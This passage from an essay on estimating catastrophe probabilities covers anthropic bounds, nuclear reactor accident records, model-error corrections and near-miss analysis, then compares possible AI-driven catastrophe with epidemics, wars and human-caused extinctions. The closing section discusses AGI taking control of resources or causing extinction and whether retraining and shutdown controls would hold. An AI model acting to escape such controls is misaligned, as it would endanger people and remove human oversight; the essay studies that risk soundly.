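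Vacuum decay is harder to rule out. In this hypothetical event, empty space would drop to a lower-energy state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. No one could observe it elsewhere and survive, so Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, as evidence instead. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier.

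The paper multiplies an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t by e^(−t/τ), where τ is now the average time between catastrophes. This gives the distribution of formation dates that observers should expect. If τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as the Earth or later. At 1.1 billion years the share falls to 0.1%, which gives the paper its main bound of at most one catastrophe per billion years. Since comparable collisions happen in nature at least a thousand times as often as in accelerators, the paper puts the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year.

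Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, called it a fundamental error to infer these risks from the Earth's late formation, because even if catastrophes often destroyed planets, most civilisations would not necessarily have arisen earlier than ours. This objection is right for disasters that strike one planet at a time. They can't destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so a planet that forms late is as likely to survive its first 4.6 billion years as one that forms early. Vacuum decay is different because it would also destroy the places where later planets would have formed. Kent withdrew the comment two days after posting it. In a revised paper dated the same day, Tegmark and Bostrom relied on the Earth's late formation mainly for vacuum decay, and thanked Kent among others for finding loopholes in the first version.

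A commentary on BioEd Online compared the method to the doomsday argument, on the grounds that it draws conclusions about unknown events from the fact of our existence alone. The method also uses data on planet formation, which this comparison overlooks, but it treats the Earth as if it were chosen at random from all inhabited planets, which is a form of self-sampling.

Thomas thinks there was no need to use formation dates. That method takes the existence of observers as given, as the 2019 models do, and so discards the strongest evidence, which is that our region of space has lasted 13.7 billion years. Applying the 5% cut-off directly to that figure gives an average of at least 4.5 billion years between catastrophes, compared with 2.5 billion from the Earth's formation date, and avoids Kent's objection. For disasters that strike one planet at a time, applying the cut-off to the Earth's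 age of 4.6 billion years gives an average of at least 1.5 billion.

### Other species and past disasters

The lifespans of other species provide a check that does not depend on Thomas's argument, because how long most of them lasted does not affect our ability to do science. The table gives annual risks calculated from figures in Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, assuming a constant risk where the source gives a median lifespan.

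| Evidence | Annual risk of extinction |
|---|---|
| Mammal species, highest fossil estimate | 1 in 560,000 |
| Mammal species over the past 66 million years | 1 in 2.5 million |
| Human-like species, median lifespan of 620,000 years | 1 in 890,000 |
| Human-like species, median of 970,000 years after correcting for gaps in the fossil record | 1 in 1.4 million |

All of these are well below 1 in 87,000, so selection is unlikely to have badly distorted that bound. The tighter bound of 1 in 870,000 has less support, because the highest estimate for mammals exceeds it. Humans may be safer than a typical mammal, since we live almost everywhere and eat almost anything, but our large bodies and long generations are sometimes associated with higher risk. Our ancestors probably drove some of the other human species to extinction, so the figures for human-like species may overstate the natural risk.

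The frequency of known disasters is another check. Asteroids at least five kilometres across strike about once every six million years, and the fossil record has 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or one every 30 million. Rougier and colleagues estimate that super-eruptions are far more common, at about one every 17,000 years. That rate is compatible with an extinction risk below 1 in 87,000 per year only if most super-eruptions leave survivors.

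People in South Africa thrived before and after the Toba eruption, and most great apes show no collapse in numbers at the time. The apes are particularly useful evidence because we would be here to study them whether or not their numbers had collapsed. ÓhÉigeartaigh also reports that newer research makes it unlikely that Toba nearly wiped out humanity.

### Hazards our ancestors did not face

The bounds apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that this excludes much of what people call natural risk, because the harm from a natural hazard depends on the society it strikes. A disease that once killed a single isolated band could now spread around the world by air. A solar storm would not have harmed hunter-gatherers but could now disable power grids. Asteroids or meteors entering the atmosphere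 prompted some kind of military reaction seven times between 1990 and 2018, and a government might one day mistake such an explosion for a nuclear attack.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that modern conditions can make natural hazards worse, but the record still provides a reference point. For a natural disease to pose an extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 a year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the natural risk by at least 14 under their most cautious bound, or 870 under their tightest. This is a useful constraint on claims about extinction, but it does little to answer Baum's other concern, the collapse of civilisation, because civilisation did not exist for most of those 200,000 years.

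They also conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but this depends on evidence from outside the survival record. They take Kennedy's lowest estimate of the chance of nuclear war in 1962, one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everyone. The risk of extinction that year would then have been 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious bound for natural causes. With Bundy's estimate of one in a hundred, it would have been 1 in 100,000, which is below that bound but almost nine times the tightest one. The comparison is also between a single year of acute crisis and an average over many thousands of years, and the one-in-a-thousand figure is only an assumption.

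They acknowledge that 200,000 years of survival cannot rule out a much higher risk from nuclear weapons or man-made climate change, and they urge similar caution about biotechnology and artificial general intelligence. The relevant record for nuclear weapons is only 81 years long. With the same two cut-offs for relative likelihood, it rules out annual extinction risks above 1 in 35 and 1 in 6.

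## What can risk models and near misses add to a short accident record?

Other evidence can supplement a record as short as the 81 years since Nagasaki. Nuclear engineers calculated the chance of a reactor accident from the smaller failures that would cause it, and studied near misses. Reactors are a good test of both methods because several have since melted down, so we can compare the calculations with what happened.

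### How a probabilistic risk assessment works

A probabilistic risk assessment breaks a rare accident down into more common events. Analysts begin by listing what could disturb the plant, such as a burst pipe, a fire or the loss of outside electricity. For each disturbance they draw an event tree, which branches at every safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree then breaks the failure of each system down into the component failures and human errors that could cause it. The frequency of one path through the event tree is

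frequency of the disturbance × chance that each safety system on the path fails, given what has already failed.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside electricity once in twenty years on average, its backup generators have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and the operators then have a 1 in 10 chance of not restoring power in time. This sequence of failures would damage the reactor core once in 200,000 years on average. Adding the frequencies of all such sequences gives the plant's core damage frequency.

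This method helps because pumps and valves fail often enough to have a long record. Siu and colleagues reject exchangeability for whole plants but consider it roughly valid for components, because the component failure rates in older assessments generally agreed with later operating experience. The assessments also revealed dangers that designers had overlooked. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 showed that a small pipe break could contribute more to the risk than the large break that plants were designed to withstand.

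Modern risk assessments are very large. The one for the Leibstadt nuclear plant in Switzerland has 21,730 basic events and more than 10,000 pages of documentation, as Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) report in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. Even so, nobody can prove that an assessment lists every possible accident.

### Eight accidents in 15,247 reactor-years

The physicist Suvrat Raju compared such calculations with the accident record in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (2014). He counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted by the end of 2012: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima. The world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years by then, which gives about one accident per 1,900 reactor-years.

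The manufacturers' figures for their new designs are far lower. Areva calculated a core damage frequency of about 1 in 1.4 million a year for its EPR, and Westinghouse about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. Officials of India's nuclear power company put the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam at 1 in 10 million.

Raju tested these figures with Bayes' theorem, starting from a prior that treats all accident rates as equally likely. After n accidents in T reactor-years, the posterior probability that the true rate is below some very low value r is approximately

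(rT)^(n+1) / (n + 1)!

At Areva's rate, the expected number of accidents at the world's reactors so far, rT, is 0.011. With n = 8, the probability that the true rate is that low is about 5 × 10^(−24).

Because a single earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, Raju repeated the test with Fukushima as one accident. The observed rate fell to one in 2,500 reactor-years, and the probability for Areva's figure rose to 3 × 10^(−18), still negligible. Raju calls this way of counting incorrect because all three reactors contribute to the operating time. That is a good reason to count eight accidents when calculating the average rate, but six is the better count for the test, which assumes that accidents are independent.

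Raju also accounted for improvements in safety by letting the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience. This raised the probability for Areva's figure to between 3 × 10^(−16) and 1 × 10^(−11), depending on how Fukushima is counted. However, the calculation limits the total improvement to a factor of fifty. If reactors have now reached 1 in 1.4 million, the earliest ones had a rate of at most 1 in 28,000, which is very unlikely to have produced six accidents. The limit therefore almost rules out in advance Areva's claim that its new design is many hundreds of times safer than the historical average.

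The accident record therefore shows that the reactors operated so far have been much more dangerous than new designs are estimated to be, but it can't show how safe a new design is. By the rule of three, supporting Areva's figure from experience alone would take more than four million reactor-years without an accident. The world's roughly 440 reactors would need over 9,000 years to accumulate them.

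### The regulator's reply

Siu and colleagues wrote their guide for the US regulator partly in response to critics who compared risk assessments with the global record after Fukushima. Their main objection to the comparison is again that plants are not exchangeable. Assessments of 61 American reactors put the core damage frequency between 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. Plants have also changed. In the mid-1990s, assessments implied about one core damage accident a century in a fleet of 100 American reactors. Later assessments imply one every 200 years, partly because plants became safer and partly because the models changed.

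The average of 1 in 20,000 is fairer to test than the manufacturers' figures, because it describes reactors that have been running for decades. The American record contains one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one accident in that time is 17%, so the record is compatible with the American assessments.

The global record is much harder to reconcile with such a low rate, although the result depends on which accidents are counted. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, counted four core melts in power reactors in 14,766 reactor-years through 2011. They treated Fukushima as one accident, left out Saint-Laurent and Greifswald, and included a 1967 British accident that is not on Raju's list, so the two lists share only three accidents.

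| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Reactor-years per accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raju, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,900 |
| Raju, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 2,500 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | 5 | about 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 |
| Siu and colleagues, United States only | 1 | 3,840 | 3,800 |

If every reactor in the world had an accident rate of 1 in 20,000 a year, the chance of four or more accidents in Rose and Sweeting's record would be 0.7%, and the chance of six or more in Raju's would be about 1 in 7,000. The world's reactors as a whole were therefore almost certainly less safe than those described in the recent American assessments. This is compatible with the regulator's position, since those assessments don't cover Soviet reactors or French ones from the 1960s.

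Other counts differ even more. Siu and colleagues list estimates ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500 a year. The highest counts the three Fukushima reactors against only 1,900 reactor-years, the experience of boiling-water reactors with similar containment. This reference class has the same problem as other narrow ones, since one tsunami caused all three of its accidents. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) instead counted accidents by severity. It found a 14% frequency of a major accident somewhere in the world in five randomly chosen years, or 67% if less serious accidents are included, and warned that the definition of an accident is fuzzy.

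Evidence that nuclear reactors have become safer is mixed. Rose and Sweeting found that the rate of incidents and accidents, based on a list of 99 events of all sizes, fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010. In a shorter list of 16 events that were more serious, the rate showed no obvious decline after the industry's first 500 reactor-years. Four core melts are too few to reveal a trend, and the 95% interval for their rate runs from one in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548.

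More operating experience will help only gradually. If the true rate is one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, the chance of 6,000 further reactor-years without one is 20%. If the rate is one per 20,000, the chance is 74%. The present number of reactors would take more than thirteen years to accumulate 6,000 reactor-years, and a record with no core melts over that time would favour the lower rate by less than four to one.

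### Thirteen generators and one tsunami

Risk assessments can produce extremely low figures by multiplying the chances of several failures. Raju describes an early General Electric calculation, from 1966, in which each of a reactor's three main subsystems would fail once in a hundred years. The company concluded that the chance of a catastrophic failure was one in a million a year (1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100).

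This multiplication is correct only if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that one in ten failures of any subsystem comes from something that disables all three, such as a fire in a shared cable room. The chance of losing all three is then at least 1/100 × 1/10, or 1 in 1,000 a year, a thousand times the company's figure. Improving the individual subsystems or adding a fourth would barely reduce this risk unless the new equipment could survive the fire.

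Fukushima is the standard example. The site had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju supposes that each has a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that exactly twelve fail is then

13 × (1/10)^12 × 9/10,

or about 1 in 85 billion a year. In March 2011 the tsunami disabled twelve of them at once. If a tsunami large enough to do this comes once in a thousand years, it makes such a failure about 85 million times as likely as the independent calculation suggests.

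Analysts have known about shared causes of failure since at least 1975, when the Reactor Safety Study drew attention to them. The Leibstadt model includes 350 groups of components that could fail together. But including a tsunami in the model requires an estimate of how often large tsunamis occur, which again means extrapolating from a short record. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) recounts that before Japan's 2011 earthquake, an influential seismologist had put the largest possible earthquake in the region at about magnitude 8.2. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9 and released roughly sixteen times as much energy. An earthquake in 869 had sent a tsunami along much of the same coast, so the danger was not wholly unprecedented.

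A risk assessment replaces one unknown rate with many better-known ones and a few that are still poorly known. If a disaster is most likely to happen through a poorly known event such as an extreme tsunami, precise failure rates for thousands of components add little to the accuracy of the overall risk estimate.

### When the model itself may be wrong

Even a careful calculation could contain a mistake, and the risk it gives does not include this possibility. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include it. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The overall probability is

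P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A report that puts the risk at one in a billion is really giving P(X | A), the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would then be 0.1%. The calculation is

- if the argument is sound: 0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000, or just under one in a billion
- if the argument is flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

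The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

A 0.1% chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible flaws into three kinds: an inadequate theory, a model that applies the theory badly, and mistakes in the calculation. Calculation mistakes are common even when lives depend on the answer. In the studies they review, hospital staff get the dose wrong in roughly 1% to 2% of cases. For risk analysts, Ord and colleagues consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation reasonable. At that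 rate, an analysis with fifty such calculations would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one mistake, although many mistakes would make little difference to the result.

If a risk is estimated at one in a billion and the estimate is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues give this answer to the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower, which they agree is possible in general. For a moderate risk such as 10%, a small chance of a flaw makes almost no difference.

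Another objection is that no argument is certain, so no risk could ever be shown to be tiny. One answer is to find a second, independent argument. If each argument has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe would be 0.1% in that case, the possibility of error would add only one in a billion to the total risk. Arguments that rely on the same theory or data are not independent, however, because a single error could undermine both, just as a single flood can disable every generator in a basement.

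The particle collider at CERN, near Geneva, is an extreme case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10^(−40) that it would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same two assumptions of 0.1%, the overall risk would still be one in a million, the same as if the physicists had calculated one in a trillion, so lowering a calculated risk that is already this small has no practical effect.

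The formula is more useful for exposing false precision than for estimating risk, because the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is usually a guess. If that chance were one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the possibility of a flaw in the collider argument would add only one in a trillion to the risk. The one-in-a-million figure therefore shouldn't be treated as the collider's real risk. Someone who doubts the safety argument still needs a reason to think that a disaster is at all likely if the argument is flawed.

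For reactors, the accident record supplies that missing number. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Westinghouse's assessment of its new reactor is badly wrong, and that in that case the reactor is only as safe as the historical average, which Rose and Sweeting put at 1 in 3,700 a year. The overall rate is then about 1 in 36,000 a year, more than fifty times the company's figure. Under the same assumptions, the rate for an older plant assessed at 1 in 20,000 would rise only to about 1 in 14,000.

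It is not excessive to allow for a 10% chance of serious error, because events have often shown assessments to be incomplete. Analysts developed detailed fire models only after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Later, a French study found that the risk while a reactor is shut down can be comparable to the risk at full power, and other countries then began to assess it too. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the US regulator's models did not capture 30% of the significant near misses at American plants between 2000 and 2010. Siu and colleagues note that the published uncertainty ranges, which typically span a factor of ten or more, usually cover only the model's input values and leave out errors in the model itself, sabotage and the effects of ageing.

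An analyst can combine a risk model with the accident record. Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979), in *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, estimated the rate of core melts from operating experience, including near misses, and used Bayes' theorem to add the Reactor Safety Study's figure as if it were one expert's opinion. They adjusted for the study's credibility, taking its critics' views into account.

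A simple version of this idea is to treat the study's figure, 1 in 20,000, as if it came from observing one accident in 20,000 reactor-years. Adding the four accidents in 14,766 reactor-years that Rose and Sweeting counted gives a combined rate of about 1 in 7,000. Someone with more confidence in the study might treat its figure as ten accidents in 200,000 reactor-years, which gives about 1 in 15,000. The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the model, and its treatment of past near misses is useful evidence for that.

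### Counting accidents that stopped early

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews reports from nuclear plants each year for accident precursors, which are events that could have led to core damage if more had gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* ranks each event by its conditional core damage probability, the chance that it would have ended in core damage given what had already happened. When equipment was out of order for some time, analysts calculate how much this increased the chance of core damage over that period.

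In July 2024, a reactor at the South Texas plant lost its outside electricity. The reactor shut down automatically, and the emergency generators and pumps started. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives this event a conditional probability of core damage of 4 in a million. The programme generally counts events for which this probability is above one in a million, and it found 74 between 2015 and 2024.

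Analysts can estimate an accident rate from precursors by adding their conditional probabilities of core damage and dividing by the number of reactor-years. If a thousand reactor-years contained ten events that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, the expected number of accidents would be 0.01, or one per 100,000 reactor-years. This method uses information from near misses that is lost when analysts record only whether each year had an accident.

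Using this method, Wheatley and colleagues found that the American rate fell about a hundredfold after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. They attribute the fall to the changes that followed the accident. For 1980 onwards they estimate an average of about 1 in 17,000 reactor-years, close to the 1 in 20,000 from the American risk assessments. This is the best support for the regulator's claim that the early record no longer describes American reactors. They put Eastern Europe's historical rate at about 1 in 2,000 even without Chernobyl, but their estimates outside the United States are much rougher because they rely on an international severity scale.

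The agreement with the risk assessments is weaker evidence than it appears, because American analysts use the same kind of model to judge how close each event came to an accident. A model that underestimates the chance of all the generators failing together will also underestimate the danger whenever a plant has only its generators left. Near misses provide a more independent check on how often the initial failures happen and whether the model included them at all.

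A long list of precursors is also less informative than its length suggests. According to Hunter, two of the 74 account for about 65% of the total risk. Both were losses of outside electricity, each with a conditional probability of at least 1 in 10,000. The total therefore depends mostly on how analysts graded those two events, much as the average death toll of past epidemics depends on the Black Death. Counting precursors without grading them would be even less informative, because a year with one very close call can be more dangerous than a year with ten minor ones.

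An analyst who counts each near miss as a fraction of an accident should also ask how likely each actual accident was to end harmlessly. Adding a full accident for every disaster to the fractions for near misses makes the total too high. For example, the regulator gives Three Mile Island a conditional probability of one because the core was in fact damaged. Wheatley and colleagues object that the stuck valve that led to the damage might have closed.

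### Ten close calls and no nuclear war

Some analysts apply the same reasoning to nuclear war by multiplying the frequency of close calls by the chance that one leads to war. Suppose there have been ten close calls in the 81 years since Nagasaki and none led to the use of a nuclear weapon. The frequency is 10/81 a year. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next one leads to nuclear use at 1/12. Multiplying them gives an annual risk of

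10/81 × 1/12 ≈ 1.0%.

Applying Laplace's rule directly to the years gives 1.2%, so counting close calls adds almost nothing. The number of close calls also hardly affects the estimate.

| Close calls since 1945 | Chance that the next one leads to nuclear use | Resulting annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 7 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1 in 12 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 1 in 22 | 1.1% |
| 100 | 1 in 102 | 1.2% |

More close calls mean that dangerous situations arise more often, but also that each was less likely to end in war, since none did. These two effects nearly cancel, and with the rule of three they cancel exactly: 10/81 × 3/10 = 3/81, the same 3.7% upper bound as before. Finding another ten forgotten false alarms in an archive is therefore no reason to double the estimated risk of nuclear war.

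Close calls are informative when there is separate evidence of how close each one came to disaster. The next table shows the annual risk for ten close calls under different assumptions about their severity.

| Chance that each close call would lead to nuclear use | Annual risk | Chance that none of the ten would |
|---|---|---|
| All 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 8,100 | 99% |
| All 1 in 100 | 1 in 810 | 90% |
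| One at 1 in 3, nine at 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 240 | 66% |
| All 1 in 10 | 1 in 81 | 35% |
| All 1 in 3 | 1 in 24 | 2% |

The absence of war is good evidence only against the last row. In the third row, nearly all of the risk comes from a single event. If that event is the Cuban missile crisis, the row's 1 in 3 chance of war is the lower end of President Kennedy's estimate. Using McGeorge Bundy's estimate of 1 in 100 instead reduces the annual risk from 1 in 240 to about 1 in 4,300. Better evidence about what leaders and commanders would have done in October 1962 could settle some of that disagreement, but adding more minor false alarms to the list would do little to settle it.

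An analyst could try to estimate how likely a near miss was to become a catastrophe by building an event tree, as engineers do for reactors. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction. For nuclear war to follow, an officer would have had to pass on the warning, commanders to believe it, and the leadership to order a launch. If the chances of these steps are one half, one tenth and one tenth, the probability of nuclear war given the false alarm is 1 in 200. Raising each of the last two chances to one fifth makes it 1 in 50.

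This calculation shows what people disagree about, but its numbers have much less support than those for a reactor. Engineers know how often a generator fails to start because generators have been started many thousands of times, but there is no similar record of leaders deciding whether to launch after a convincing warning. The steps may also share a cause. A political crisis that makes an officer more likely to believe a warning would probably affect the commanders and leaders too, so multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent would repeat General Electric's mistake.

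The close-call method also leaves out wars that would begin without a false alarm. For example, a government losing a conventional war might decide to use a nuclear weapon. Adding up the risk from past false alarms would miss this possibility, even if each alarm were graded accurately.

### Rerunning past disasters

Woo, who studies catastrophe risk for insurers, proposes examining past events more generally for the ways they could have turned out worse. For each event, an analyst asks what small change would have led to disaster and how likely that change was. This gives a range of possible losses, with probabilities, instead of the single loss that occurred.

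Near misses are most useful when the condition that was missing has a known probability. In October 2012, Superstorm Sandy reached Boston at low tide. At high tide, it could have flooded up to 6% of the city. Four months later, another storm surge also arrived near low tide. Because tides are predictable and the timing of storms does not depend on them, an analyst can calculate how often storms of this kind would flood the city. Ten storms that missed high tide would not be evidence that the city's sea defences are adequate.

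The volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat shows the method's value and its limits. Before 1995 it had last erupted in 1630, so Laplace's rule would have given an annual chance of about 0.3%. But the volcano had also been restless in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, and Woo suggests these episodes were failed eruptions. Woo multiplies the frequency of unrest by the chance that it leads to an eruption, and gets a baseline of about 1% a year. The volcano erupted in 1995 and destroyed the island's capital two years later.

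With three periods of unrest in about a century, an annual risk of 1% implies that each had about a one in three chance of becoming an eruption. After three periods of unrest with no eruption, Laplace's rule gives a chance of only one in five, which makes the annual risk 0.6%. Woo's higher estimate has to come from knowledge of how volcanoes work. Part of the increase over 0.3% also comes from using only the last century, since nobody knows how many earlier periods of unrest went unrecorded.

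Many of Woo's examples are easier to find in hindsight. In December 1994, hijackers planned to fly an airliner into the Eiffel Tower, but French commandos stormed the plane after an informant revealed the plan. Woo puts the chance that the informant would have failed at 10% or more and argues that a successful attack might have led to better cockpit security before September 2001. But an analyst in 1995 would have had to pick this plot out from many other dangers that never led to disaster. Looking only for precedents of disasters that happened makes warnings seem more reliable than they were. A fair test would choose near misses in advance and check how many came before something worse.

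The method can also be biased if analysts only ask how events could have been worse, because small changes could have prevented many disasters. An estimate of the long-run risk of terrorism should include both the chance that the Eiffel Tower plot would have succeeded and the chance that the attacks of September 2001 would have failed.

### Luck or sound safeguards?

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from rare events. An organisation needs an interpretation of its history that is both shared and correct, but March and colleagues warn that the methods they observed guarantee neither. Near misses are especially open to dispute. After an officer correctly rejects a false alarm, one person may conclude that the warning system is dangerous, and another that the human check works.

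Both may be right, because the event should raise the estimated frequency of false alarms and slightly lower the estimated chance that an officer will accept one. Which effect matters more depends on what people expected beforehand. Another correct rejection is mildly reassuring if they already knew that false alarms were common, but the alarm itself matters more if they thought one was nearly impossible.

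A near miss is most worrying when it shows that safeguards are less independent than people thought. General Electric's three subsystems each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year. If they were independent, exactly two would fail in the same year about once in 3,400 years. If a shared weakness made two fail together once a century, such an event would be about 34 times as likely. Seeing two fail together should therefore make us much more suspicious of a shared weakness, even if the third subsystem worked perfectly.

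What stopped the accident also matters. When terrorists attacked the In Amenas gas plant in Algeria in 2013, a stray bullet caused a power cut that shut the plant down and prevented the explosion they wanted. Nobody could rely on that happening again. At Fukushima Daini, about 12 kilometres from the reactors that melted down, one of four outside power lines survived the earthquake and tsunami, and the operators used it to keep control of the plant. Wheatley and colleagues credit outstanding accident management as well as the surviving line. The operators' skill is some evidence that a well-trained crew could save another plant, but only if that plant still had power.

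People often find near misses reassuring. Woo describes how people who live through an event that does little or no damage tend to become complacent, and how others' lack of concern reinforces their own. Organisations also investigate major disasters more thoroughly than events with smaller losses, even though the same weakness may have caused both. The cruise ship Costa Concordia had repeatedly sailed close to the Italian island of Giglio to entertain passengers and islanders before it struck rocks there in January 2012. Each safe passage was weak evidence that the route was survivable, but the ship's distance from the rocks was much better evidence of how little room the crew had for error.

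The opposite mistake is to treat a precaution as unnecessary because the disaster never came. In 1976, authorities on the French island of Guadeloupe evacuated many people during a volcanic crisis, and critics long condemned the decision because no major eruption followed. Researchers later reconstructed the evidence available at the time and estimated the chance of an eruption. Woo reports that they found the danger high enough to justify the evacuation.

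## Which past events, if any, are comparable to an AI-driven catastrophe?

Analysts can check a reactor's risk assessment against thousands of reactor-years of experience, including several meltdowns. AI has no such record, because it has not yet caused a disaster anywhere near the scale of those on Steinhardt's list. An estimate based on history therefore has to use other kinds of cases. Researchers have tried earlier technologies, epidemics and invasive species, organised groups of people, and the animals that humans drove to extinction. The resulting estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

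### Earlier technologies

AI is a technology, and *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* points out that no technology has killed 1% of humanity within a decade. Bombers and machine guns made the world wars deadlier, but the paper's list counts those deaths under war. Steinhardt concludes that the arrival of a new technology alone can't raise the risk far above the historical base rate.

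In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) used this comparison to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would cause human extinction. Freitas-Groff listed inventions that could have seemed threatening when they were new, none of which wiped out humanity, and applied the Jeffreys prior. This gives the next such invention a 0.6% chance of causing extinction if every invention counts separately, and a 6.3% chance if each broad category counts once. Those figures correspond to 81 inventions and about seven categories. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the inventions are counted, much as Ada and Byron got different forecasts from the same ten years without an earthquake.

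Pooling AI with earlier inventions also assumes they are exchangeable. Most machines do nothing until someone uses them, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that advanced AI can plan, cope with unfamiliar situations, operate other tools, run in many copies and help to develop further technology. They think the combination matters more than any single ability. The comparison also treats nuclear weapons as harmless, although they are still dangerous.

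### Epidemics and invasive species

Four of the 17 events on Steinhardt's strict list were epidemics. A new disease can kill on that scale because it copies itself and its victims have little defence against it. Steinhardt thinks AI has similar properties, since it can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and humans have not evolved to resist it.

But most new diseases and predators don't wipe out their victims. Prey evolve better defences, and a predator that eats nearly all its prey starves. A disease that kills too many of its hosts can't keep spreading. The exceptions are mostly predators with other food and diseases that can survive in a second species.

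AI currently depends on people to operate power stations, make chips and repair data centres, so an AI system that killed most of humanity would probably soon stop working. That protection would weaken if robots took over the work. AI differs from a natural disease in that companies design and test it to be useful.

### Armies, governments and companies

Another five of the 17 events were wars. Steinhardt attributes these, along with much overhunting and habitat destruction, to coordinated groups of people seeking resources, land or power. Humans evolved to cooperate in groups of about 150, but developers might be able to train AI systems to cooperate in groups of any size.

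Freitas-Groff used governments and companies to estimate how much of the world's resources AGI might control, reasoning that an organisation is in some sense more intelligent than any of its members. Organisations hold between 5% and 50% of resources, depending on the measure. This comparison suggests a loss of human control more than mass death. Across all the comparisons, Freitas-Groff's average estimates were 16% to 26% for AGI's share of resources and 0.03% to 4% for the chance of extinction by 2070.

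AI systems might take part in a massacre that soldiers and employees could refuse to join. But AI systems that competing companies build for different customers have no obvious reason to act together.

### Animals that met humans

The most alarming comparison is with species that encountered a more capable species. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, mammals died out at roughly ten times the normal rate, and large mammals suffered most. Steinhardt, following a scientific review, attributes the extinctions mainly to humans and partly to climate change. People hunted in groups, used tools and could live on other food when one kind of prey became scarce. They could cause extinctions without intending to. Losses were lightest in Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans and their ancestors.

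Freitas-Groff's figures for this comparison range from zero to 67%, depending partly on which animals are counted and how exceptional humans are taken to be. Choosing humans as the model because they were extremely destructive biases the estimate, as does studying a type of disaster because one has just happened. Steinhardt leaves open whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction. People also design today's AI and can test it, retrain it and switch it off, while mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them. Researchers disagree about how well these controls would work on a much more capable system.

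The table gives Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance that AGI causes extinction. The averages give less weight to cases that seemed less informative.

| Comparison | Lowest | Weighted average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 | 0.005% | 0.06% |
| Harm from AI systems so far, extrapolated | 0 | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Threatening inventions | 0.6% | 3.9% | 6.3% |
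| Species displaced by more capable ones | 0 | 6.7% | 67% |

The average for displaced species is more than 1,200 times the average for known extinction risks. Using a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very high values, lowers the estimate for displaced species from 6.7% to 0.5%.

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep finding comparisons that suit it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows what someone has to believe to reach a given estimate. High estimates rely heavily on what humans did to other animals, while the lowest rely partly on asteroids and exploding stars. But a low risk from natural hazards is weak evidence about the risk from a new technology.

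### Do shared features justify a number?

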